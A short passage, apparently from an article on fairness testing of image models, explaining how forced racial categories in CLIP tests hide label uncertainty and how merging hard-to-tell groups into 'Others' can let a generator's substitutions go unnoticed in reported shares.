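Racial categories have the same problem. In the classifier test, CLIP had to assign one of four races to every face, so it would have labelled a person with one white and one Asian parent as either white or Asian. CLIP has 0% in the last column of that table because the test allowed no other option, so the figure doesn't show that its labels were certain.

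Adding categories can make the labels less reliable. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to identify the race of faces. The participants were right 89–97% of the time for white, Black and Asian people but often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people with one another. FairFace made similar errors, so the researchers combined these three groups into "Others". This made the labels more accurate, but a generator could now replace every Latino person with an Indian one without changing any of the reported shares.
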